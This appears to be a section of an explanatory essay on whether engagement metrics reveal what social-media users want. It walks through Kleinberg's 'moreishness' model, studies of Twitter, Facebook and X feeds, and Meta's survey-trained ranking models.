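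Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who has a reflective self and an impulsive self and views items one at a time. The reflective self gains v points on average from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also subtracts W points, because the user could be doing something else. The impulsive self wants another item with probability p, and when it does, the user continues automatically. They call p the "moreishness" of the content.

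On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items. The user then views another p/(1 − p) items that only the impulsive self wants. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if the benefit would be negative. The table shows what happens with v = 1.3 and W = 1:

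| Content | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| More moreish (p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Still more moreish (p = 0.75) | 10 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Too moreish (p = 0.8) | – | – | 0, user quits | 0 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.923, p = 0) | 13 | 0 | 13 | 3.9 |

A platform that saw sessions grow from 10 items to 13 couldn't tell whether its users were better off or had lost all the benefit they used to get. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit abruptly, and this would surprise a platform that had taken longer sessions as a sign of happiness.

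Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.04 for every increase of 0.1 in p, the benefit climbs from 3 points to 4 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.87, where sessions are longest. The curve for an overoptimised reward model is similar.

If the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must create a stronger urge to keep consuming than the best content does, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough.

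Platforms can look for other evidence of moreishness, such as whether fewer people open the app as sessions grow longer, whether users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, and whether people report less satisfaction after long sessions. But the model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. This assumption is easier to accept when someone keeps eating crisps than when someone plans to watch documentaries and then happily watches comedies.

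### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about these tweets in random order. Because people choose whom to follow, the chronological tweets show roughly what they would see without the algorithm.

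The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of their opponents | −0.17 |
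| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. For political tweets, then, their behaviour conflicts with the preferences they stated. But they slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets overall, so the ranking presumably did reasonably well on other topics.

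Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person by reranking the roughly twenty tweets according to whether the person wanted to see more like them. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement ranking. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore become more one-sided. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, the feed was much less hostile and did not become more one-sided.

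Each person had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so few may have been civil tweets from opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study measured reactions to single tweets, so it doesn't show whether the ranking has a lasting effect on how people see their opponents.

### Learning from snap decisions

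People click through a feed quickly, and quick choices can reflect biases that people wouldn't endorse if they took more time. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether an algorithm picks up these biases. They asked 981 people to choose films that strangers had recommended, and randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from their own group, compared with 3.1 points for people in a rush.

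The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, and the second about 1 place higher. In a repeat with 753 white men, the men's choices showed no statistically significant favouritism, but the algorithms still ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 and 1.9 places higher. An algorithm averages over many choices, so a bias too small to detect among individual clicks can push a whole group's posts down the ranking.

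Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They compared News Feed, which people scroll through quickly, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends and which users report considering more carefully. Among posts that 662 American users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those from friends of the user's own race about 1.2 places higher. They detected no bias in the friend suggestions. The results were similar for Hindus and Muslims among 200 users in India.

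The laboratory results are better evidence for the effect of haste, because the two Facebook algorithms differ in many ways. For friend suggestions, the researchers also asked how familiar each person was rather than whether the user wanted them as a friend. Still, the Facebook results suggest that bias can build up. In a smaller group of users, same-race friends had written 45% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten posts in their News Feed, and 60% of the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on.

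These findings seem to conflict with those of Milli and colleagues. Stated preferences reduced favouritism by race and religion, but not by politics. Some political favouritism is apparently deliberate, so a platform can't remove it by giving people more time or asking them what they want.

To correct for automatic biases, Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users what they want and learning which kinds of content get more clicks than their answers justify. The platform can then adjust the rankings for everyone.

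### Putting people's answers into the ranking

Meta now uses surveys in a similar way for Reels, Facebook's short videos. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. Its inputs include the main system's predictions of likes, viewing and other engagement, so clicks still provide much of the information, and the model learns from the survey answers how to interpret them. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the model was trained to predict those answers, but total engagement also rose, by 5.2%.

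The choice of survey question matters too. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, tried to predict whether users would return the next day. The model was right 78% of the time, and 83% when it also used people's answers about whether they would come back for similar posts. Asking whether a video was worth the user's time, or matched their interests, didn't significantly improve the predictions. A company that mainly wants return visits therefore has little reason to ask whether the time was well spent. Users can also expect to return without being glad to, just as Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's example, might expect to smoke again tomorrow.

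A 14-day test that used predicted answers about returning raised sessions per user by only 0.03%, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Another option is to interview people about their whole feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people approved of 56% of posts and disapproved of 22% in feeds built from such an interview, compared with 50% and 28% in a baseline feed. Having people specify a feed by filling in a structured form themselves produced no reliable improvement.

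Some researchers have tried rankings that aim to benefit society as well as the user. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting posts that bridge political divides or adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a ten-day experiment on X.

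In Stray and colleagues' experiment, daily use rose by 0.32 minutes on X but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and people reported slightly worse experiences. X, at least, could have reduced polarisation without losing engagement. But neither time spent nor reported experience would have shown that polarisation had fallen.

Feeds can also change the preferences they are supposed to infer. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions. Dolan (2026), in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, reports that switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the shift. Milli and colleagues suggest this may be because people follow accounts the algorithm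 shows them, and those accounts then appear in their chronological feeds. A system that learns from later clicks is partly learning from the effects of its own earlier recommendations.

### Where clicks are an adequate guide

People's answers can also mislead. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that participants might say what they think a researcher wants to hear, although none of the 50 people they asked guessed that the study was about race. People may also describe what they wish they wanted. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with less reliable sources. When the participants designed a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable posts and found the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. But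 choosing serious news for someone else is easy, and the participants didn't have to use the feed themselves. The researchers also excluded people whose stated preferences matched their engagement, so we can't use the study to estimate how common the gap is.

People's answers about what they want can also be uninformed. Someone looking for work, for example, may prefer jobs that they have no chance of getting. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) treats rankings based only on preferences, or only on the chance of being hired, as misaligned with job seekers' welfare, and uses field experiments to develop rankings that combine the two. In this case, knowing more accurately what people want would not be enough to make good recommendations.

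Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* that deferring to people's choices leaves their mistakes in place, while steering everyone towards the same choice ignores real differences between them. They propose that AI should help each person work out what they want on reflection. This would respect individual differences, but people's conclusions might depend on how the AI led the discussion.

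Behaviour is a reasonable guide to what people want when they have to think before they act. Shopping is probably the best example, because a purchase costs money. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left shoppers substantially better off than a standard list of bestsellers, though some gained more than others. But economists usually calculate such gains from people's choices, so the result partly assumes that shoppers want what they choose. Adding a friend is also fairly deliberate, which fits the lack of detectable bias in Facebook's friend suggestions.

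Clicks can also be adequate for quick choices if the content isn't very tempting and every item is worth about the same. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much users lose in this case. Suppose p is never above 0.05, the average value per item always stays within 0.02 of 1.3, and the best content for the user leads to sessions of 10 items. If the platform maximises engagement, the user then loses at most about 0.5 points per session, compared with a benefit of about 3. A platform for short science lessons might meet these conditions, but one that mixes lessons with celebrity gossip and plays the next video automatically probably wouldn't.

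An action that looks deliberate, such as following a news outlet, isn't always good evidence of what someone wants. Chronological feeds rely on who users follow, but in *Frictions in News Consumption*, a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) found that people build up the list of outlets they follow largely passively. Someone may still follow an unreliable outlet only because they have never got round to removing it.
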